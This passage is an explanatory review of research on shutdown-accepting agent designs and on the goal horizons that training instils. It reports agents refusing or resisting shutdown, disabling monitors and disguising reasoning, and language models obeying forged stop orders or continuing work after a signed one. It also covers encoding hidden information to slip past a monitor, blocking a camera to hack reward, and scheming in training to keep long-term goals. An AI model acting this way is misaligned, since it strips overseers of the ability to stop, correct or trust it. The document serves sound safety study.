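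Thornley and colleagues accept this drawback deliberately, since an agent that reliably chose the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. People can also grant a longer run themselves when they see it would help. This works well when they supervise the agent closely, but poorly when the agent is the first to notice that more time would help. If "length" covers every way a run can end, including accidents, a neutral robot would not make even a small sacrifice to get out of the way of a truck.

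Hudson raises a different problem: an agent of this kind treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain. The agent compares plans separately for each length of time it might run, so the likelihood of each length doesn't affect the comparison. Even if a command fails once in a million times, the agent may prepare for what it would do in that case.

### Acting as if updates could be refused

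Hudson's corrigibility transformation takes an existing goal and changes what the agent gets for each action. First, the designer gives the agent a free and effective way to refuse updates, which include shutdown. An agent that can refuse for nothing has no reason to spend anything on blocking an update in other ways. Then the designer sets the reward for each action to the long-term return that the agent predicts under its original goal if it refuses updates, plus a fixed bonus δ if it accepts them instead:

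$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_{refuse})+\delta\cdot I(i=\text{accept}).$$

Here Q is the predicted return and I is an indicator. The agent maximises this quantity one step at a time, so its plans for the future affect each choice only through Q.

In Hudson's example of the tile that may trigger a shutdown request, suppose the target is worth 32 and is 5 steps away by the direct route or 9 steps away by way of the button that disables requests. Suppose also that γ is 0.95, the tile triggers a request 9 times in 10, and the bonus is 8.

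| | Go straight, refuse | Go straight, accept | Button first, refuse | Button first, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | **24.8** | 2.5 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Transformed goal | 24.8 | **32.8** | 20.2 | 28.2 |

Under the original goal, the direct route fails if the agent accepts shutdown. The transformed goal gives that route full credit for the target even if the agent stops on the way.

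Hudson proves that, until someone sends an update, the transformed agent performs as well on the original goal as an agent that simply pursued it, and that no other corrigible goal would make it perform better. The proof assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent also lets people interrupt an action halfway, because it receives its reward when the action begins. It gains nothing by rewriting its goal, since the change would come too late to affect the reward for the action that made it.

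To test the design, Hudson put two kinds of shutdown tile in the grid, one connected to a designated channel and one not. The agent should accept shutdown requests through the channel but disable the unconnected tile. These are the percentages over 64 training runs.

| Training | Accepts designated shutdown | Disables the designated tile | Reaches the target when only the other tile is active |
|---|---|---|---|
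| Ordinary reward | 6 | 11 | 98 |
| Large reward for accepting | 9 | 11 | 98 |
| No option to refuse | 0 | 63 | 63 |
| Corrigibility transformation | **89** | 3 | 100 |

The tile sent a request only 90 per cent of the time, so 89 per cent is close to full acceptance. The large reward was four times the reward for the target, but the trained agents unexpectedly walked on and refused shutdown instead of doubling back over the tile to trigger requests. They had all first practised on runs in which shutdown was refused, which may explain why the reward had so little effect. A large reward worked better in the fruit-picking experiment, where the agents that received it accepted 74 per cent of updates when fruit was scarce, compared with 95 per cent for agents with the transformed goal.

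Hudson's experiment with language models is weaker evidence. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the models disabled their monitor in 1 per cent of runs, down from 73 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning almost disappeared. But the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so a model that merely follows instructions would do the same.

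The transformation also requires training a part of the agent to predict what happens after a refusal, which means letting refusals take effect during training. As with Thornley's proposal, blocking an update in some other way must have at least a small downside for the agent, because it has no reason to avoid methods without one.

### Rewards in layers

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no agent that maximises a single discounted stream of reward can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent receives zero reward for ever once it is shut down, it can take an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and some disasters give it positive reward.

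The agent won't switch itself off if it expects a return above 0 from continuing. It always replaces its rewards with the constant $\bar r$ when it can, because this yields $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, more than any plan that leaves the rewards unchanged. It will also go through a disaster if that is the only route to a valuable resource.

This is a narrower result than it sounds. It shows that certain rewards give bad incentives, not that every single reward does. A shutdown timer, for instance, makes being off worth more than staying on after the end date. Nayebi's own alternative is also a single number, a weighted sum of five rewards:

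1. Deference: +1 for waiting for a person's approval before acting, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.
5. The task itself, with a reward between −B and B.

The weights make the earlier rewards outweigh the later ones. For example, with B = 1 and a smallest possible impact penalty of 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 34 = 68 and loses at most 67 through the other rewards (44 for truthfulness, 21 for impact and 2 for the task), so the agent waits whatever the task offers. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells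 the truth and has as little impact as possible, and only then considers the task.

Over many rounds, the proof also requires the gain from waiting now to exceed anything the agent could win later by not waiting. Raising the weight on deference by x raises the gain now by 2x, but it also raises the later rewards at stake by up to 2xγ/(1 − γ), which is less than 2x only if γ is below ½. At γ = ½ the effective horizon, in Hutter's sense, is a single step, so the guarantee is strongest for agents that hardly plan. For agents that look further ahead, Nayebi's appendix requires the designer to limit the rewards by clipping them, a condition missing from the theorem in the main text.

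Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has altered. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops, and no procedure can always tell whether a program stops. Nayebi states that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether misbehaviour is possible within a fixed number of steps. That seems too strong, since test runs can easily miss misbehaviour that happens once in a billion runs. The step limit also applies only to the check, so an agent that behaves well for all the steps inspected may still have an objective that extends far beyond them.

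### Whose request counts

Unlike an agent that stops at a set time, an agent that stops on command has to know whether the command came from someone with the authority to give it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) studied this in seven current language models. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on software tasks, and in the main tests they let the model check whether a request carried its operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of cases on the three sets of tasks.

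Without the signature check, the models faced a trade-off. The table shows results on the third set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2, for genuine requests and fake ones planted in files the models read.

| Model | Ignores genuine requests, with check | Ignores genuine requests, no check | Obeys planted requests, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
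| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that readily obeyed real requests tended to obey forged ones too, so the agent needs a way to verify a designated channel of the kind Hudson assumes. But in the recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models treated an order to stop as a deadline. When Kimi K3 was told that its budget was nearly gone and that it should stop at once, it wrote: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

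These models had no special reward for accepting shutdown, so the results don't test any of the designs. They do show why it matters whose commands each design makes the agent obey.

| Design | What the agent must know | Whom it obeys | What it does before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown timer | The time, and how reliably it can switch off | Nobody before the set time | Works for rewards up to the set time and makes sure it will be off |
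| Equal-length preferences | What each plan yields at each possible length | Anyone who reaches the button | Works well at each length without paying to change the length |
| Corrigibility transformation | Its long-term return if it refused updates | Only people using designated channels | Pursues the original goal as though no update would stop it |
| Layered rewards | Whether the switch works, its messages are true and its effects are small | The person who approves its actions | Asks before every action |

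An agent with equal-length preferences won't give up anything to prevent shutdown by anyone, so a thief can stop it as easily as its owner can. Hudson's agent loses only the incentive to block designated updates, so it resists the thief but also keeps every other long-term incentive of its original goal. If that goal has no end date, the agent still gains from gathering resources and defending itself against everyone outside the channel, much like an agent with a corrective reward. Nayebi's agent is the most restrained of the four, but a person has to approve each action it takes.

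A designer could also apply Hudson's transformation to a goal that counts rewards only up to an end date. The agent's predictions would then extend only to that date, so it would have little reason to gather resources for later. It would also accept an earlier stop through the designated channel. As with any end date, the designer would give up long-term work.

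## What horizon a trained system acquires

The designs described so far assume an agent that maximises its objective exactly as the designer wrote it. Developers train a neural network by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process doesn't write an objective directly into the network, so researchers have to work out what objective, if any, it has acquired.

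Suppose a designer trains an agent in ten-minute episodes, during which it can pick up two coins a minute. An agent that wants coins before the episode ends collects 20. An agent that wants as many coins as possible over all time also collects 20, as long as nothing it could do in those ten minutes would bring it more coins later. Both earn the same reward, so training adjusts them in the same way, and the length of the episode doesn't determine which one the designer gets.

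### Where an episode ends

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". One is any unit that seems natural to the designer, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The other is the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about the results of its actions. This stretch cannot extend past the end of training. If training runs from January to the beginning of July, no adjustment to the model can depend on what an action leads to in August.

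The horizon a system acquires in training can differ from the one its designer had in mind. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and a designer might think of each prediction as a separate episode. But in the usual kind of network, the calculations made at one position also feed into later predictions, so training rewards the model for preparing for those as well.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can each day either take a reward of 1 or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the designer calls each day an episode. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 by taking or 10 by giving. Otherwise, it gets 1 by taking or 0 by giving. Taking always earns 1 more that day, but an agent that always gave would earn 10 a day, while one that always took would earn 1. Carlsmith's understanding is that simple policy-gradient methods teach the agent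 to take. These methods make an action more likely when a high reward follows it, but they don't credit yesterday's giving for today's higher reward.

He isn't certain this always holds. If an agent can't tell good days from bad ones, a reward of 10 may be higher than expected and make the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did that day, including giving. His doubt is reasonable because one learning method had made a similar error in an earlier experiment.

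### Learners that cooperated with their later selves

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | ½ |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −½ |

Krueger and colleagues tested learners in an environment where an agent cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting always earns the agent ½ more at the current step, but cooperating raises its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. They set the discount factor to 0, which should make the agent optimize only its current reward, and counted a learner as failing if it cooperated more often than it defected. A designer might want the learner to defect because one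 that optimizes only its current reward has no incentive to change its surroundings, or its users, to make later rewards easier to earn.

A plain policy-gradient learner almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop of selection that trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often failed, especially when the intervals were short, even though the rewards had not changed and each learner still optimised for a single step.

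When several steps pass between selections, the outer loop can favour learners whose cooperation has raised their later rewards. Yet learners also failed when selection took place at every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then favours cooperators because their current and past actions are correlated. A learner that tends to cooperate probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is more likely to be in the better row of the table. It outscores a habitual defector even though its latest act of cooperation lowered its reward by ½.

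Q-learning could fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It chose at random one time in ten and otherwise took the action it rated higher. While cooperating, it rarely tries defection, so its rating for defection rises slowly. Once that rating exceeds its rating for cooperation, the learner defects repeatedly. Every defection after the first earns a reward of −½, so the rating soon drops back.

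To remove the effect, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although it still reached 20 per cent in some cases with ten learners and selection at every step. The rotation did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where selecting for accurate predictions of clicks made users' interests change faster and further.

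These results show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee one-step behaviour. But the systems were tiny (the policy-gradient learner had a single adjustable number), and the results don't show how strong the effect would be in a large model. A company that compares trained models by their results over several weeks also adds an outer loop, as in the earlier example of the trading agent restarted each morning. Carlsmith thinks such loops may exert much weaker pressure than the training adjustments themselves.

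### Why training may leave longer-term goals in place

Carlsmith argues that a model may acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode even if the designer has identified the episode correctly and nothing in training rewards attention to what comes after it.

Training acts on what a model does, so a model whose objective is to collect coins for ever loses reward only when it gives up coins during an episode to get more afterwards. In many training environments, that choice never arises. Even when it does, training rarely eliminates every behaviour that slightly reduces reward.

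The next premise is that goals don't usually come with time limits. If a model learns the goal of getting a mathematics problem solved, and always has five minutes to solve it, it may still have that goal after the five minutes are up. Training would have to add indifference to everything later as an extra feature. A model also may not measure time as its designer does. It may have learned to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of words, and it is unclear how such a limit would apply to a job that lasts for weeks.

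Carlsmith also offers humans as a precedent. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence the very distant future. He warns against reading much into this, since many thoughtful people concentrate on the near term. He also warns that AI researchers who care about the distant future may too readily assume that any reflective mind would do the same.

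The main counterargument is that long-term goals reduce a model's reward whenever it acts on them. A model would score badly if it used its five minutes to write an appeal to the world to solve the problem within a century. In the coin example, the designer could add a machine that takes four minutes to build and produces coins only after the episode. The agent that wants coins forever builds it and collects 12 coins during the episode instead of 20, and training makes that choice less likely. Designers can search for such situations and train on them.

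This works only while the model doesn't understand its situation. Suppose it knows that it is in training and that building the machine will lead to changes in its goal. A model that wants coins for ever may then leave the machine alone, because it expects to collect more coins in the long run if its goal survives. It now behaves like a model with a ten-minute horizon, but it does so to protect its long-term goal. Carlsmith uses the term "scheming" for performing well in training as a way to gain power later.

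Carlsmith considers another route, in which training gives a model a long-term goal because a model that cares about the distant future and understands training has a reason to score well. Lengthening a model's horizon might therefore raise its score. But training changes a network in small steps, and each step would have to raise the score. Carlsmith compares this to making tiny changes in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in the hope of giving him a passion for the distant future. He finds this route implausible but doesn't rule it out, noting that intuition also misleads people about whether eyes could evolve gradually.

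The argument shows that short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals, but not how often long-term goals appear. Its weakest premise is that goals have no time limit by default. This is doubtful because much trained behaviour may not be aimed at any lasting outcome. A model's goal might be to answer a question honestly, for example, with nothing further to pursue once it has answered. Or its behaviour might come from a collection of habits that don't form a single objective with a horizon.

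Carlsmith's often-quoted estimate of about 25 per cent is the probability that a somewhat better-than-human model would be scheming to a substantial extent, if developers trained it by the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long, real-world tasks, and if it pursued goals coherently and understood its situation. The estimate is sometimes taken for the probability that training produces a long-term goal, but a scheming model must also conclude that scoring well in training is a good way to pursue that goal.

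### Rewarding long-term results in advance

Developers may also want a model to have long-term goals. A company that wants an AI system to maximise next year's profit can reward it immediately for actions that a manager expects to be profitable, since the company can't wait a year after each action to see what happened. If the manager's forecasts were perfect, the training adjustments would be the same as if the company had waited.

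The system might then learn to aim at either next year's profit or the manager's approval. Aiming at profit becomes more likely as the manager gets better at judging plans and harder to fool. But Carlsmith points out that forecasts are usually a less precise signal than results. A manager may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years without seeing the harm it will do to others. Training then can't distinguish a system that aims for honest success from one that aims for success by any means.

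Ordinary safety training is somewhat similar. When a developer trains a chatbot to refuse to help make bombs, the training conversations are short, but the developer wants it to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes makes a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, partly because it gives the model more practice in reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that he finds part of this intuition hard to justify. But training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the following year, and it penalises a model that sacrifices this month's reward for next year's.

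A model with short-term goals can still be useful for long-term work. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. The person can't invent a plan but can recognise a good next step, so they rate each step the model proposes. The model's only goal is a high rating for the step it has just proposed. If the ratings are accurate enough, the model's best way to earn high ones is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars. This assumes that good plans are easier to recognise than to devise, that the developer can produce a model with such a narrow goal, and that the model can't seize control of the ratings.

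### Approval in place of foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it in the episode. MONA adjusts it only according to the reward for that step and an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be:

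$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\left[r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right].$$

Here π is the policy, $s_i$ is the state at step i, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. An agent can still learn to take a first step towards a distant result, but only if the overseer expects that step to help. The agent gains nothing from a step that makes a later reward easier to obtain in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

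The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesirable strategy that takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which it had to run against its own tests. It earned reward for correct tests, however easy they were. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and then wrote poor programs. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

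In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

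A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues had reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it earns more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes, even if this takes many more steps. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box.

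Farquhar and colleagues also varied the number of steps the training optimised over in this grid, and reward hacking became more common as that number rose. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still did the task properly at some horizons. An agent with an intermediate horizon optimises over a window that moves forward as it acts, and they warn that its later choices can affect its present ones in ways that are hard to predict.

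### What the approval may depend on

The protection disappears if the approval depends on what actually happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to put the nationality back into the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it.

They therefore rank forms of approval by how much each relies on outcomes. In the safest and most restrictive form, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a somewhat less restrictive form, which they used in their main experiments, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. A prediction market could draw on more knowledge, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without explaining why. In the least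 restrictive form, the overseer watches the whole episode and rewards the step according to the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA's designers acknowledge other limits. The method doesn't prevent hacking within a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers to the tests, or flattering a user. An agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about a step, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge. The method also gives up good strategies that people don't understand. The designers' example is "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to expert players at the time and turned out to be brilliant. For these reasons, the designers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought people could still detect and correct.

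The results also don't show what horizon the trained models acquired. Both language tasks had only two steps, and the experiments measured behaviour in the tasks the models had trained on. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive to learn multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a model will have none, since it might have acquired such tendencies elsewhere, for example from efforts to give it a character. Carlsmith's concern about forecasts applies here too. Approval for steps that seem useful later is short-term feedback about long-term results, so it could in principle teach a model to care about those results for their own sake.

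### A reproduction with a learned overseer

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the approval exactly because they knew the intended behaviour. A real overseer has to estimate it. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) rebuilt the public code and replaced the exact approval with a learned one. For each step, two simple classifiers estimated the probability that it belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

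| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published contrast, but they come from data the MONA team released, not from new training runs. Only the last row is a new result. The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it failed to do the task 88 per cent of the time.

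Heath attributes this to too little training. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can hardly push a box has little opportunity to block a camera, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath thinks longer training might produce a competent agent or might bring the hacking back.

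### Deadlines in language models

Researchers can also ask language models directly to weigh the near future against the distant future. In June 2026, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 960 investment questions to each of 30 models. Every question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most also stated a time horizon for the decision, from one month to fifty years. The questions also varied in the order and labels of the options and in the background story.

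With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payoff.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

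Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied in most detail, chose the late payoff about half of the time. When they swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payoff in at most 6 per cent of pairs at these deadlines, so it was mostly choosing whichever option came first. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, and became more likely to choose the late payoff as the deadline moved from one year to five. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 as well as the two in the table, chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

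Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reason about deadlines. They attribute the high scores to a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. But the larger payment arrives in exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten. Moving that payment to year seven would help distinguish the rule from real reasoning. They have better evidence about two of the smaller Claude models, whose answers at twenty and fifty years depended heavily on the order of the options.

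The order of the options also affected answers to questions without a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payoff 94 per cent of the time when it came second and 17 per cent when it came first, so its overall rate of 55 per cent is not evidence of a balanced attitude to the future. Claude Opus 4.7 and the small Qwen models preferred the ten-year payoff in either position.

### Discount rates that depend on the method

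Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a standard set of 27 questions that psychologists use to measure impatience. Each question offers a choice between a sum today and a larger sum days or weeks later, and the answers give a hyperbolic discount rate, κ. Human volunteers in an earlier study had a rate of about 0.013 a day, at which $100 in 100 days is worth $43 now. Two Qwen models, a Gemini model and a Claude model were more patient by this measure, with rates between 0.0016 and 0.0025, at which the same $100 is worth $80 to $86.

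A different method gave nearly the opposite result. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the later sum until the model changed its answer. For Qwen3-4B, the average rate was 0.076, about thirty times the questionnaire's figure. When the model had to explain its reasoning first, it kept choosing the immediate sum on 17 of the 27 questions, even when the later sum was twenty times as large. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its reasoning at one point was that inflation might reduce the value of waiting.

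So the model doesn't seem to have a stable discount rate for either method to measure. Its answers depend on how it is asked, and a designer who concluded from the questionnaire that it was patient would badly mispredict its other choices.

### Looking inside the model and steering it

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents stated time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. At one layer, a simple classifier applied to this activity distinguished texts oriented to the short term from those oriented to the long term with 99 per cent accuracy. But deadlines of one to five years still didn't affect the model's choices. Finding a representation of time inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model acts on it, much less that the representation marks the end of the model's own objective.

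They then tried to change the preference. They calculated a direction in the model's activity that separates short-term from long-term text, and added a multiple of it while the model was running. At the most effective setting, the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. These changes also shifted the model's open-ended answers between dealing with immediate emergencies and discussing long-term strategy. Larger multiples made the text worse.

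Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The intervention worked best several layers before the one where the classifier was most accurate, and the same region also carries unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. They tested steering only on this one small model. The method cannot yet give an agent a ten-minute objective, because making a model talk more about the near term is very different from making it place no value on later rewards.

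### From answers to actions

A questionnaire can't reveal an agent's objective horizon, even if the answers are perfectly consistent. The deadline in each investment question belongs to the imaginary investor. Following it shows that a model can work to a deadline that isn't its own, which a model with any horizon might do to give a good answer. The model also receives none of the money and loses nothing by choosing to wait, so its answers don't show whether it would give up anything of its own to prepare for the future.

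Carlsmith proposes a more direct test, which would train models on episodes of different lengths before they understand that they are in training, then check whether they give up coins now for more coins after the episode. This would measure how a model's horizon varies with episode length, which neither the MONA experiments nor the investment questions do.

The question becomes more practical with language agents that keep a memory between jobs. *Agents in the Large* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software organises an agent's work around one bounded task. In this arrangement, the agent may run for hours, remember earlier tasks and reuse what it learned, but everything it does still serves the task at hand. This describes the software around the model, and the model's own aims could be broader or narrower. Memory lets an agent influence its later sessions, but does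 not necessarily give it a reason to.

An agent that writes notes for its next session because its instructions tell it to is just doing its present job. In a better test, writing notes would lower the agent's score. Suppose the score depends only on the coins the agent collects in the current ten-minute session. Writing a note takes one minute, so the agent collects 2 fewer coins, but the note would let the next session collect 10 more. An agent with a horizon of one session doesn't write the note. If an agent does write it, the experimenter can check whether it still does so when no later session will follow, or when the next session belongs to an unrelated agent. The absence of a note would be harder to interpret, because a capable agent that suspects a test may not write one, for the same reason that the coin collector left the machine alone.
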